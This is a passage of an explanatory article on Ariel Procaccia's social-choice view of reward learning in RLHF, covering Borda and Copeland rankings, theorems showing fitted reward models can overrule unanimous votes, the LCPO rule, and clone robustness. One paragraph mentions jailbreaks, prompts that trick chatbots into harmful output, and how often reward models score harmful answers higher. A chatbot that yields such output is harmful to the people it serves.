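# Ariel Procaccia's social choice approach to AI alignment from human feedback

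## Reward learning as a vote

Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard University, works on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's differing preferences into one decision. Since 2023, Procaccia and a group of coauthors have applied this theory to a step in training language models. Developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, fit a single numerical score to those judgments, and train the model to produce answers that score well. People often disagree, and one score cannot agree with all of them. The group argues that the fitting step therefore works as a voting rule, even though nobody chose it as one. They say researchers should test it as they test other voting rules, against axioms, which are properties that an acceptable rule must have on every possible set of votes.

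### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that already writes fluently and aims to steer it toward better answers without a full written definition of "better". People find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to specify one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the group's survey of the field, describes the standard procedure.

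Annotators first see a prompt and two answers to it, and mark the answer they prefer. In voting terms, each annotator is a voter and each prompt-answer pair is a candidate.

Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r_\theta(x,y)$ that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, usually those of a neural network. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time; a lead of 1 point means winning about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

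$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\left(1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-))}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss when the preferred answer leads by a wide margin. When the scores have the pair in the wrong order, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

Finally, the developers train the language model against the reward model. They maximise the average score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

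$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales, so small differences in score can have large effects. With $\beta=10$, if one answer scores 0.3 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about twentyfold during training.

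### Two readings of disagreement

Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other. The loss function uses these numbers but not the annotators' reasons, and the choices of the 40 have two quite different interpretations.

One explanation for disagreement among annotators is that some of them made a mistake. The marquis de Condorcet proposed this statistical view of voting in the eighteenth century. It assumes that there is a correct ranking and that each vote is a noisy estimate of it, so a good voting rule finds the ranking most likely to be correct. Under this view, fitting a score to the votes estimates the correct ranking, annotators are interchangeable, and more data brings the result closer to the truth. The view suits questions such as which of two summaries misstates a date.

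The other is that the 40 want something different. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that this is the normal case in alignment, because people legitimately hold different values or priorities. If the prompt asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, a careful annotator who puts independence first and one who puts safety first may never agree. Fitting a score then aggregates their preferences, since there is no common ranking to recover, and collecting more comparisons only measures more precisely how divided people are. Whether the resulting compromise is acceptable has to be argued on other grounds, and social choice theory offers axioms for this purpose.

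Real data surely contain both kinds of disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give conditions under which the difference does no harm. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. If hidden context makes people's valuations vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, then, under a mild further condition, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to the population, which is close to the noise reading.

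The guarantee fails when particular answers matter much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. Yet the answer that mentions the grant loses the comparison by 80 to 20, so training suppresses it. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that stronger preferences should always win, since deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

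### Why the fit is a Borda count

Under idealised conditions, reward learning is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. It ranks candidates by their average share of wins against the others. The more familiar version, in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival placed below it, produces the same order.

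The argument is short. Fix one prompt and a finite set of answers, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. Write $P(y\succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and suppose there are enough data to know these shares exactly. Let every answer have its own free score $r(y)$, which the developer can adjust without moving any other score. Up to a constant factor, the slope of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is

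$$\sum_{z\neq y}\left[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\right].$$

At the minimum this slope is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)=\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma(r(y)-r(z)).$$

The left side is the total of $y$'s actual win shares, which is its Borda count times the number of rivals. The right side is the total that the fitted scores predict. The fit therefore matches each answer's total, though it may get individual pairs wrong. Adding one half to both sides, as if $y$ had tied with itself, turns the right side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$ is the same function for every answer and always increases with $t$. One answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

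One assumption is that all answers appear in comparisons equally often. If some appear more often than others, the win share becomes a weighted average, and the ranking depends partly on which answers the developers happened to sample. Another assumption is that each answer's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes all the scores with the same parameters.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual totals equal to predicted totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the connection with Borda voting in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF.

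Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked it in a simulation in which the answers were numbers between 0 and 1. An answer $a$ below 0.8 was worth $a$ to everyone. An answer above 0.8 was worth $2a$ to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still $a$. Answers above 0.8 therefore had the highest average values, but they won only about half their comparisons. The fitted scores closely followed the share of comparisons each answer won rather than its average value.

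A second experiment used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into harmful output. The model fitted only to harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, and the model fitted to both sets did so in 25.1%. This shows that pooling conflicting judgments changes which answers a real reward model scores higher, but it is weak evidence for Borda in particular, because many ways of mixing two standards would raise that rate.

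### Five voters and two winners

In a small example of the rule, three of five voters rank the answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Each row below gives the share of voters who prefer the row's answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

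B has the highest total, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. Solving the equations with A's score set to 0 gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. B's unanimous win over C lifts its score above A's, even though three of the five voters prefer A to both B and C.

The Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat by majority, gives the order A, B, C. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers collapse the annotators' votes on each pair into a single majority label before fitting. An answer's win total is then the number of majority contests it wins, so the same Bradley-Terry fit produces the Copeland ranking, and the winner changes from B to A. Because A never loses under these labels, its score would grow without limit, but a small penalty on large scores keeps it finite and leaves the order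 unchanged.

The case for A is majority rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey from outside the group, lists as a known defect of Borda that it can fail to elect an option that beats every other option head-to-head. A's supporters could add that B wins only because the comparison includes C, an answer that nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins by three votes to two.

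The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while two voters rank A last. Borda rewards broad acceptance, which may be desirable in a single model that has to serve everybody. Critics reply that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, give a statistical argument for using Borda in systems that vote with predicted preferences. They prove that Borda is robust to prediction errors, meaning that its output on the predictions is likely to match its output on people's true preferences. No rule that always follows a consistent set of majority verdicts has this robustness. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture, explains Borda's robustness informally by saying that if two candidates' true Borda scores are far enough apart, noise is unlikely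 to swap them.

If the Bradley-Terry model described the population correctly, the answer with the higher score would win a majority in every pair, and Borda and Copeland would rank the answers the same way. Their rankings can differ only where the model is wrong about the population, and differences in people's values are an obvious reason it might be.

### From virtual democracy to RLHF

Procaccia came to this problem from work on systems explicitly designed for voting. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for machines to make ethical choices when ethicists disagree on the principles. The system collects comparisons from many people, learns a model of each person's preferences, combines these into a summary model, and applies a voting rule to the predicted preferences when a dilemma arises. The researchers tested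 it on about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The choice of voting rule hardly mattered because the summary model assumed the same noise around every alternative. The paper proves that under this assumption Borda, Copeland and most other common rules accept the same winner.

The group called the approach virtual democracy and, in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), applied it at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops to charities. Staff had been assigning donations by hand, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, 15 of whom completed all the individual sessions. Participants compared possible recipients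 that differed in factors such as distance and local poverty, and could also write explicit scoring rules. Each then chose the model that best matched their views. For every donation, the system ranks the possible recipients by each person's model and combines the rankings by Borda count, which the researchers chose for its simplicity and robustness to noise. On historical data, the algorithm spread donations more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without longer trips.

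The food-rescue system kept each person's preferences separate until the vote, and its designers chose the voting rule openly. RLHF usually pools everyone's comparisons and fits one model to them. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) called such pooling a "leap of faith", because the noise model was built for a single decision maker with imprecise perceptions. They asked which axioms the fit satisfies anyway. When each alternative has its own freely fitted score, the fit respects a suitably defined form of unanimity, and an extra vote for $a$ over $b$ can only help $a$ and hurt $b$. But the fit does not always follow the majority. In one of their examples, $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 3 to 2, $b$ beats $c$ by 10 to 1, and the fit puts $b$ first, much as in the five-voter case. When they drew three-candidate datasets at random from those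 with a consistent majority ranking, the Bradley-Terry fit violated that ranking in 16.6% of them. Because the datasets were random rather than annotators' judgments, the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. They did not consider their counterexamples pathological, but concluded that the results on the whole supported the method.

The project on RLHF ran from September 2023 to May 2024 and reached a more negative conclusion. Ge and colleagues no longer assumed that each score could be set freely. They required every score to come from a shared formula, as in a real reward model, and under that restriction the fitted scores can contradict even a unanimous vote. Several other groups were connecting voting theory with RLHF in the same months, including Siththaranjan and colleagues, and Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who wrote a position paper. By June 2026 there was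 enough work for the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which appeared in SIGecom Exchanges, a newsletter for researchers in economics and computation. In their introduction, the newsletter's editors call the scoring process "voting in disguise".

Developers can also replace many of the human comparisons with a written constitution, a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge the answers. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the aggregation problem from answers to principles. People still have to choose the principles and decide what happens when two of them conflict.

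## Why standard reward learning can overrule a unanimous vote

When every answer has its own free score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, which never contradicts a unanimous preference. Real reward models instead compute all their scores from shared parameters, and Ge and colleagues proved that the fitted model can then score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice but still regard the failure as serious, because unanimity is the strongest agreement votes can show and every standard voting rule respects it.

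### Voting with linear scores

Ge and colleagues study a simple kind of reward model with shared parameters. A language model represents each candidate $c$ as a list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(c)$. The reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,\phi(c)\rangle=\theta_1\phi_1(c)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(c).$$

Developers can build a linear reward model by replacing the last layer of a trained language model with a linear layer fitted to the comparisons. The features stay fixed, and the comparisons determine only that layer's weights. Many developers train the features too, so Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case.

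Each voter also has an unobserved weight vector and ranks the candidates by the scores that vector gives them. In this setting, which Ge and colleagues call linear social choice, the voters' rankings and the final result must all come from linear scores.

A ranking is feasible if some weight vector produces it without ties. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example with three candidates and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the candidates in one order and a negative weight reverses it, so only two of the six possible rankings are feasible, and the middle candidate can never come first. With $m$ candidates, the number of feasible rankings grows at most like a power of $m$, with an exponent proportional to $d$, while the total number of rankings is $m!$, which is far larger when $m$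 is much bigger than $d$. Classical voting rules can output any ranking, so almost none of them works here unchanged.

Ge and colleagues test rules against two main axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, the result ranks $a$ above $b$. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, and that ranking is feasible, the result is that ranking.

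The second axiom needs the feasibility condition because a linear score sometimes cannot follow the majority. One of the paper's examples has three features. Six candidates have the value 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and a seventh, $a^*$, has 1/4 on all three. Each of three voters has a different favourite among the six and ranks $a^*$ second, so $a^*$ beats every other candidate by majority. But the score of $a^*$ is at most three quarters of the largest weight (ignoring signs), and one of the six always scores that largest weight, so no linear score can put $a^*$ first.

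### The theorem and a three-voter example

A loss-based rule chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\,\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a\succ b}$ is the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Setting $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ gives the Bradley-Terry loss. Theorem 3.1 of the paper covers any loss function $\ell$ that takes a value below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. Every linear rule that minimises such a loss violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency for some candidates and votes. The condition on $\ell(0)$ only excludes losses that are already minimal when all candidates tie. The theorem therefore applies to hinge loss and exponential loss as well as to Bradley-Terry.

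The failure of majority consistency is the less surprising of the two, since Borda also fails it when each candidate's score can be set independently, as the earlier five-voter example showed. Pareto optimality fails only because the candidates' scores depend on the same weights.

The proof uses three candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a near-copy of each. Suppose the first feature measures how detailed an answer is and the second how warm it is. Two voters like detail but care four times as much about warmth, so their weights are $(1,4)$. The third voter prefers short answers and doesn't care about warmth, so their weights are $(-1,0)$. The table gives each candidate's score for these voters and under the Bradley-Terry fit, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

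| Candidate | Features | Two voters | Third voter | Fit, for small ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (2−ε, 1) | 6−ε | −2+ε | 0.936−0.468ε |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.468 |
| b′ | (1−ε, 1) | 5−ε | −1+ε | 0.468−0.468ε |
| c′ | (−ε, ε/2) | ε | ε | −0.468ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two voters rank the candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All three prefer c′ to c. The two voters prefer c′ because it is slightly warmer, which they value more than the lost detail, and the third prefers it because it is slightly briefer.

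To find the fit, first set $\varepsilon=0$, so that each copy coincides with its original. The loss is then four times the loss for a, b and c alone, plus a constant. Two weights are enough to give a and b any scores while c stays at 0, so these three candidates behave as if their scores were free. The fitted scores must therefore match each candidate's actual total of win shares. Candidate b wins two thirds of its comparisons with c and one third of those with a, a total of 1, which puts its score exactly halfway between theirs. Write $t$ for b's score and $2t$ for a's. Candidate a wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the others, so

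$$\sigma(t)+\sigma(2t)=\tfrac{4}{3},$$

which gives $t\approx0.468$. The only weights that produce these scores are $(t,0)$. The fit rewards detail and ignores warmth.

For small positive $\varepsilon$, the fitted weights stay close to $(0.468,0)$, so c′ scores about $-0.468\varepsilon$ and c scores 0. The fit therefore ranks c above c′, contradicting all three voters. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the two voters' ranking is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair. The copies need not be extremely close for this to happen. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fitted weights are about $(0.42,0.09)$ and c′ still scores about −0.04.

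The published proof mistakenly gives the two voters' weights as $(1,1)$, which would make them prefer c to c′. Any positive weights with the second more than twice the first, such as $(1,4)$, give the stated ranking, so the theorem stands. Nasipuri and colleagues note in a footnote that the value is wrong and can be corrected. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, keeps $(1,1)$ and moves c′ to $(-\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$, which also works. Rawat simulated this version 30 times with noisy votes and 60% of voters in the larger group. At 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry fit violated both axioms in every run. Violations became more frequent with more data, as the theorem predicts.

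### How disagreement elsewhere outweighs agreement

The six candidates form 15 pairs, the voters disagree on 14 of them, and a single weight vector must be fitted to all 15. Without the third voter, the failure would disappear, because scaling up the weights $(1,4)$ could bring the loss almost to zero, while any vector that put c above c′ would have a loss of at least $\log 2$ per voter on that pair.

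In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain that when voters disagree on a pair, a large score gap in either direction gives somebody's vote a high loss. If the feature differences of the disputed pairs point in enough different directions, they effectively limit the length of the weight vector. Within this limit, pairs whose features differ a lot have the most influence on the weights. Candidates c and c′ have almost the same features, so any weights within the limit give them almost the same score, and correcting their order hardly reduces the loss.

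In the example, ranking c′ above c requires a warmth weight more than twice the detail weight. For very small $\varepsilon$, the best-fitting weights at that limit predict that a beats b in 55% of comparisons, while the unrestricted fit predicts 61% and the true figure is 67%. Ranking c′ above c would add about 0.14 to the total loss on the disputed pairs, but the reduction in loss on the unanimous pair shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

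Hollender and Kraiczy also show the effect with a single voter. They place three candidates at $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-\delta,\delta)$, with $\delta$ very small. The voter cares mostly about the second feature and prefers the third candidate to the second. If the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is close to $(1,0)$ because the first candidate is far from the other two. This fit ranks the second candidate above the third, contrary to the voter's preference.

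Adding up the voters' weight vectors would have avoided the problem. If every voter's weights score c′ above c, so does their sum, which here is $(1,8)$. Developers cannot do this directly, because they observe comparisons rather than weights. Comparisons of this kind also leave the length of each voter's vector unknown, so they do not determine how much each voter should count in the sum.

In this proof, the fit overrules a small unanimous preference. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fitted scores imply that 51% of people prefer c to c′. If developers trained a language model on these scores with $\beta=10$, the ratio of c's probability to that of c′ would grow by a factor of about 1.5, which is in the wrong direction but not dramatic. The theorem guarantees that failures exist for every loss of the stated kind, but it does not estimate how large or common they are.

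### Training on majority labels

Ge and colleagues analyse a possible fix that is already common practice, fitting to majority labels. The loss then has one term for each pair with a majority, however narrow.

Theorem 3.6 shows that the change guarantees pairwise majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss that takes a value below $\ell(0)$. If the majority ranking is feasible, scaling up weights that produce it brings the loss as close to its minimum as desired. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and that pair has a loss of at least $\ell(0)$. In the example, the majority labels give the two voters' ranking, so the fit returns that ranking and puts c′ above c.

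Pareto optimality still fails in other cases, and no choice of loss can prevent this. Theorem 3.7 covers every linear rule that uses only the majority verdicts, whether or not it minimises a loss. The proof extends the earlier example with $a^*$ to four features. Eight candidates have the value 1 or −1 on one feature, and a ninth, $c^*$, has the value 1/5 on all four. A majority prefers $c^*$ to each of the others, but again no linear score can put it first, so the rule must rank some other candidate above it. For each candidate that the rule might rank above $c^*$, Ge and colleagues construct five ballots that produce the same majority verdicts but in which all five voters prefer $c^*$ to that candidate. The rule receives the same input from each set of ballots, so whichever candidate it ranks above $c^*$, in one of these sets every voter prefers $c^*$ to that candidate.

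In classical voting, the ordinary Copeland rule also uses only majority verdicts, but it satisfies Pareto optimality because it can output any ranking. With linear scores, the rule needs to distinguish a 3 to 2 vote from a 5 to 0 vote, and a majority label discards that difference.

### Filling the ranking from the top

The group's own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), uses the majority verdicts together with a list of the unanimous pairs. It builds the ranking one position at a time:

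1. Give each candidate a Copeland score, the number of other candidates it beats by majority.
2. For the first position, consider the candidates from the highest Copeland score down, and choose the first one that some weight vector can rank first while also ordering every unanimous pair correctly.
3. Fix that choice and fill the second position in the same way from the remaining candidates, then continue to the end.

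Each test in this procedure is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The program looks for weights with

$$r_\theta(x)\ge r_\theta(y)+1$$

for every pair in which $x$ must rank above $y$. These pairs include the positions already filled, the candidate under test against all those not yet placed, and the unanimous pairs. The 1 rules out ties. It excludes no feasible ranking, because multiplying the weights by a large enough number widens every gap to at least 1. For $m$ candidates, the rule needs at most on the order of $m^2$ such programs.

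In the three-voter example, the Copeland scores of a, a′, b, b′, c′ and c are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the voters agree unanimously only that c′ ranks above c. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weights $(10,40)$ give scores of 60, 59, 50, 49, 1 and 0. Every required gap is at least 1, so these weights pass the test at each position, and LCPO returns the majority ranking.

The example with $a^*$ shows what happens when the majority ranking is not feasible. Candidate $a^*$ has the highest Copeland score but fails the test for first place. The first voter's favourite has the next highest score and passes, so it is ranked first. Then $a^*$ takes second place, and the others follow in majority order. This ranking matches the first voter's ballot exactly, although the other two voters both prefer $a^*$ to the winner.

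LCPO satisfies both main axioms and two more (Theorem 4.3). Majority consistency, which differs from pairwise majority consistency, requires that a candidate whom most voters rank first comes first in the result. LCPO satisfies it because such a candidate has the highest Copeland score, and any supporter's ballot is a feasible ranking that puts the candidate first. Winner monotonicity requires that the winner stays first if a voter moves it up. LCPO satisfies this because moving the winner up cannot help any rival against it or make a new rival eligible for first place.

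In Rawat's simulation, LCPO never violated Pareto optimality, and it never violated pairwise majority consistency once there were at least 100 comparisons per pair. It restored agreement at the bottom of the ranking, but like the Bradley-Terry fit, it still ranked answer a first, even though the smaller group likes that answer least.

LCPO also fails separability, an axiom requiring that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, pooling their votes produces it too. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven candidates in which LCPO ranks candidate a first and candidate b second for a group of five voters, and does the same for a group of three. When the groups vote together, LCPO ranks b above a. A developer who collected comparisons in two batches could see the same reversal after merging them.

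### Kemeny's rule loses unanimity too

Kemeny's rule returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' ballots. In classical voting, it satisfies Pareto optimality and separability. The obvious linear version, which picks the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements, keeps separability and pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues were surprised to find that it loses Pareto optimality.

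The counterexample has 20 candidates, seven features and six voters. The features divide the candidates into one pair, {1, 2}, and six groups of three. Every voter ranks these seven groups in the same order. Within each group, the order of the candidates depends on which of two feature weights is larger. Each voter prefers 1 to 2 and reverses the standard order in exactly one group of three, a different group for each voter. A majority therefore supports the standard order in all seven groups, but no linear score can produce all seven orders at once, because that would require $\theta_1>\theta_2>\dots>\theta_7>\theta_1$.

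Linear Kemeny has to reverse at least one group. Reversing the pair contradicts all six voters on one comparison, which brings the total to 24 disagreements with the ballots. Reversing a group of three satisfies one voter but contradicts the other five on three comparisons each, which brings the total to 30. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks 2 above 1, although every voter ranks 1 first.

Theorem 3.1 does not cover linear Kemeny, because the number of disagreements is not a convex loss. Yet the failure has much the same cause as in the Bradley-Terry example: violating one unanimous comparison can add fewer disagreements than getting many disputed ones wrong. Ge and colleagues also tried restricting linear Kemeny to rankings that respect every unanimous pair. This guarantees Pareto optimality but breaks separability, because a pair that is unanimous in one group may no longer be unanimous when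 two groups are pooled, which removes a constraint.

### What the rule needs and what it leaves open

The model assumes that every voter ranks all the candidates, but real annotators each compare only a few pairs. This assumption strengthens the negative results, because the Bradley-Terry fit fails even with complete information. It also makes LCPO harder to use in practice. Ge and colleagues reply that the rule requires only knowing which candidate the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, and developers could estimate both from samples. Developers could also fit a weight vector to each person's comparisons and infer the rest of that person's ranking, as Procaccia and other coauthors had done in their work on virtual democracy.

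LCPO also assumes that each voter's ranking comes from a linear score, which guarantees that at least one feasible ranking respects all the unanimous pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption without collecting complete rankings. If no weight vector respects every unanimous pair, LCPO cannot fill even the first position and returns nothing.

Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a language model that has them. The axioms concern only the order of the candidates in the data, and many weight vectors produce the same order. In the example, $(1,4)$ and $(10,40)$ rank the six answers identically, but the second makes every score gap ten times as large and so shifts the language model much further in training.

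Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. They offer linear social choice as a framework in which researchers and engineers can compare RLHF methods, and did not set out to outperform existing ones.

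## Whether the fault lies in the rule, the reward model or the data

The counterexample of Ge and colleagues uses a reward model with two weights, whereas developers train large neural networks. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a unanimous vote can also lose in two richer kinds of reward model. Their proof addresses the objection that the failure comes from the toy model and that a richer one could put c′ above c without changing anything else.

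### Polynomials and small neural networks

According to Hollender and Kraiczy, disputed pairs limit a linear model's weights. The weights mostly fit common kinds of comparison and large feature differences, which leaves little room to fit a unanimous pair of near-identical answers. Extra parameters help only if the data don't constrain all of them. With two features and three answers that do not lie on a line, a linear model can produce any scores, and the Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity, but adding a fourth answer is enough to make the fit violate it.

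Their first theorem covers polynomial reward models, which can also use squares and products of the features, up to any fixed degree. It shows that Bradley-Terry training and similar losses still violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with two features and three voters.

Suppose the features measure helpfulness ($x$) and harmlessness ($y$). Two voters care only about helpfulness and the third only about harmlessness. One answer lies at $(0,0)$ and a second at $(\delta,\delta)$, which is slightly better on both features, so all three voters prefer the second. The smallest version of the construction has two more answers, at about $(1.52,-2.04)$ and $(1.88,-2.75)$, and the voters split two to one on every pair that includes either of them. If each answer could be scored independently, the scores that fit the votes best would be about 0.5 and 0.9 for these two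 and near 0 for the first two. The function $-x-y$ produces almost exactly these scores. It predicts the votes well because the more helpful answers in the data are also much less harmless. But it lowers an answer's score for being helpful and for being harmless, although no voter dislikes either quality, so it ranks $(\delta,\delta)$ below $(0,0)$.

For higher degrees, Hollender and Kraiczy add answers until no other polynomial of that degree fits as well. A model of degree $d$ needs $d(d+1)+2$ answers in total, which is 14 for degree 3 and 112 for degree 10.

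Their second result concerns neural networks with one hidden layer of $d$ ReLU units. Each unit switches on along a line in the feature plane, and the network is linear between these lines. Since $d$ lines divide the plane into at most $1+d+d(d-1)/2$ regions, any large enough group of answers has three in the same region, and those three determine the network's slope there. Hollender and Kraiczy place $d$ such groups so that they determine the network's behaviour near the unanimous pair. They prove that, for every width $d\ge2$, Pareto optimality can fail under some finite limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers of a fixed architecture.

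### Typical data and evenly spread data

Both proofs fix the model first and then construct data on which it fails. For any given data, a polynomial of high enough degree or a wide enough network can give every answer its own score, so the fit is again a Borda count and respects unanimity. The network construction compares every pair of answers and uses 27 answers at width 2, 1,683 at width 10 and about 1.5 million at width 100, though smaller sets might also produce the failure. The theorems show only that no fixed model of these kinds respects unanimity on all data. They do not estimate how often a reward model in use overrules a unanimous vote.

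Using a large reward model does not fully avoid the problem either. Developers need a reward model to score new answers, and a model that scored each training answer independently would have learned nothing about new ones. Developers therefore want the model to share some parameters across answers, and Hollender and Kraiczy consider it unlikely that trained models reach the unconstrained optimum.

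They also looked for data on which the failure disappears. For a linear reward model, only the difference between the two answers' feature vectors matters in a comparison. If these differences all have the same length and their directions are spread evenly, any convex, nondecreasing loss that is bounded below and has a positive slope at zero satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two voters differ.

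The proof uses the symmetry of such data, which makes a voter's loss depend only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the voter's own. If the fitted vector gave a low score to a direction that every voter likes, rotating it toward that direction would reduce its angle to every voter's vector and so lower every voter's loss. The vector therefore could not have been the best fit. The guarantee also holds for answers that did not appear in training.

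Pairwise majority consistency still fails on evenly spread data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If voters are divided between two weight vectors, the axiom forces the result to jump from one to the other as the split crosses 50%, even though a compromise might be better.

The lengths may also vary within bounds, as long as they vary in the same way for every direction and voter. The guarantee can fail when length depends on direction. In one counterexample, the directions are evenly spread but the lengths trace an ellipse, and the fit again violates Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy completed the proof with the help of GPT-6. Developers could easily fix this problem by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Evenly spread directions are harder to arrange, since real features have hundreds of dimensions or more, and developers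 might have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. Nobody has yet worked out how many comparisons would be enough.

### Near-duplicate answers

Uneven data can also distort the result when the reward model can give each answer any score, and a richer model doesn't help in that case. An answer's Borda count depends on which rivals it faces, and some answers may appear in the data many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce such approximate clones, because their samples tend to cluster around a few answers.

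In an invented example with three answers, Z beats X with 60% of the vote, X beats Y with 80%, and Z beats Y with 55%. Adding up each answer's vote shares gives 1.20 for X, 1.15 for Z and 0.65 for Y, so X comes first. Suppose the sample also includes X′, a paraphrase of X that splits the vote evenly with X and does equally well against the others. X gains 0.50 from the new comparison and Z gains 0.60, so Z now leads by 1.75 to 1.70, although nobody's opinion has changed. The number of paraphrases in the sample is a poor reason for choosing Z, even if Z could be defended as the winner because it beats both X and Y by majority.

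Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this complaint into an axiom. Let $r$ be the scores learned from a set of answers $M$, and let $r'$ be the scores after adding an answer $x'$ close to some $x$ in $M$. A method is robust to approximate clones if for every $M$ and every tolerance $\delta>0$ there is a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that whenever $\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon$,

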